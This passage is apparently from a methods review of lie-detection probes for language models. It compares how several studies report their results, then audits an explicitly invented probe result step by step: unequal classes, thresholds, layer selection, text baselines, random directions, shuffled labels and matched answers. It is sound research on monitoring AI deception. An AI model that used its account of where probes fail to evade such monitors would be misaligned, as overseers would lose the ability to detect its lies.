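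| Cooney and colleagues | Three metrics with standard errors across models, thresholds set on chat answers, public data and detectors | Random directions and trained text classifiers, which are absent from the main text |
| *The Truth Was Never Gone* | Matched trials, results for two ways of training the probe, negative results | Exact class counts, confidence intervals, raw activations |
| *AgentDecept* | AUROC together with catch rates at several false-alarm rates | False alarms counted per run, like the catches |
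| Hopkins and colleagues | Fine-tuned detectors beside prompted ones, public datasets | A larger human check of the labels |

Al Zami and colleagues ran by far the most controls, but other researchers have to ask for the code to repeat them. Cooney and colleagues ran fewer, but anyone can download their data and detectors and run the missing controls. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends reporting the uncertainty of every score, but acknowledges that it couldn't do this for its main results because the exact class counts were not kept.

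### A worked audit of an invented result

Suppose researchers collect a model's answers to 20 prompt templates. They train a linear probe on some of the answers and test it on 500 others, 100 lies and 400 honest answers. No question appears in both the training and test sets. They report 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.91. The study and its measurements are invented, but the chance values calculated from its class counts would apply to a real study with the same counts.

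1. Unequal classes. Calling every answer honest would be right 80% of the time. The probe is right 90% of the time because it catches 70 lies and flags 20 honest answers, which makes its balanced accuracy 0.825. Catching 90 lies and flagging 40 honest answers would also give 90%, so the researchers should publish both counts. They may claim that the probe did better than a constant guess on these answers.

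2. Alarm threshold. The researchers set a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary chat answers. On the test set, it catches 55 lies and flags 12 honest answers, so the false-alarm rate there is 3%. They may claim a catch rate of 55% against a no-skill value of 3%. If one chat answer in 1,000 were a lie and the probe caught the same share of them, only about 5% of its flags would be correct.

3. Luck and selection. With these class sizes, a useless detector would exceed 0.56 only once in 40 tests. Even with the best of 16 independent layers and a free choice of sign, it would exceed 0.60 only once in 40. Luck therefore can't explain 0.91. But the researchers chose the layer by its test score, and when they choose it on the training data instead, the AUROC is 0.89. Resampling whole questions gives an interval from 0.84 to 0.93. They may claim that the scores are related to the labels, with an AUROC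 of 0.89, and they have to recalculate the earlier counts for the new layer.

4. Text alone. They train three text classifiers on the same labels, using the full prompt and answer. The best one scores 0.84, and the paired interval for the probe's lead of 0.05 runs from 0.02 to 0.08. They may claim that the probe finds a little more than these classifiers do. A more capable reader might still find all of it in the text.

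5. Random directions. The central 95% of 1,000 random directions reaches 0.82. The probe is above this, but a probe trained on similar answers nearly always would be, so the researchers may not claim anything new. The result would matter more for a zero-shot direction, which would need to score well above 0.82 on this dataset to be interesting.

6. Control task. They shuffle the labels within each template and retrain the probe, 99 times. The average score is 0.83 and none of the shuffles reaches 0.89, for a p-value of 0.01. Most of the probe's advantage over 0.5 could therefore come from recognising templates that produce many lies. They may claim that it has also learned something that varies within templates.

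7. Matched honest answers. They collect 80 new lies and 80 honest answers to the same questions after the same prompts. The AUROC falls to 0.66, with an interval from 0.58 to 0.74, and random directions reach 0.61. They may claim that the probe ranks a lie above a matched honest answer about two times in three. They may no longer present 0.89 as a measure of how well it detects lying.

8. Cheaper detectors. They ask the model whether it lied and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". This scores 0.68 on the matched answers, and the paired interval for the probe's difference from it runs from -0.10 to 0.06. They may not claim that the probe is better than asking. They may claim that it saves the computation needed to process the extra question, because it uses activations the model has already produced.
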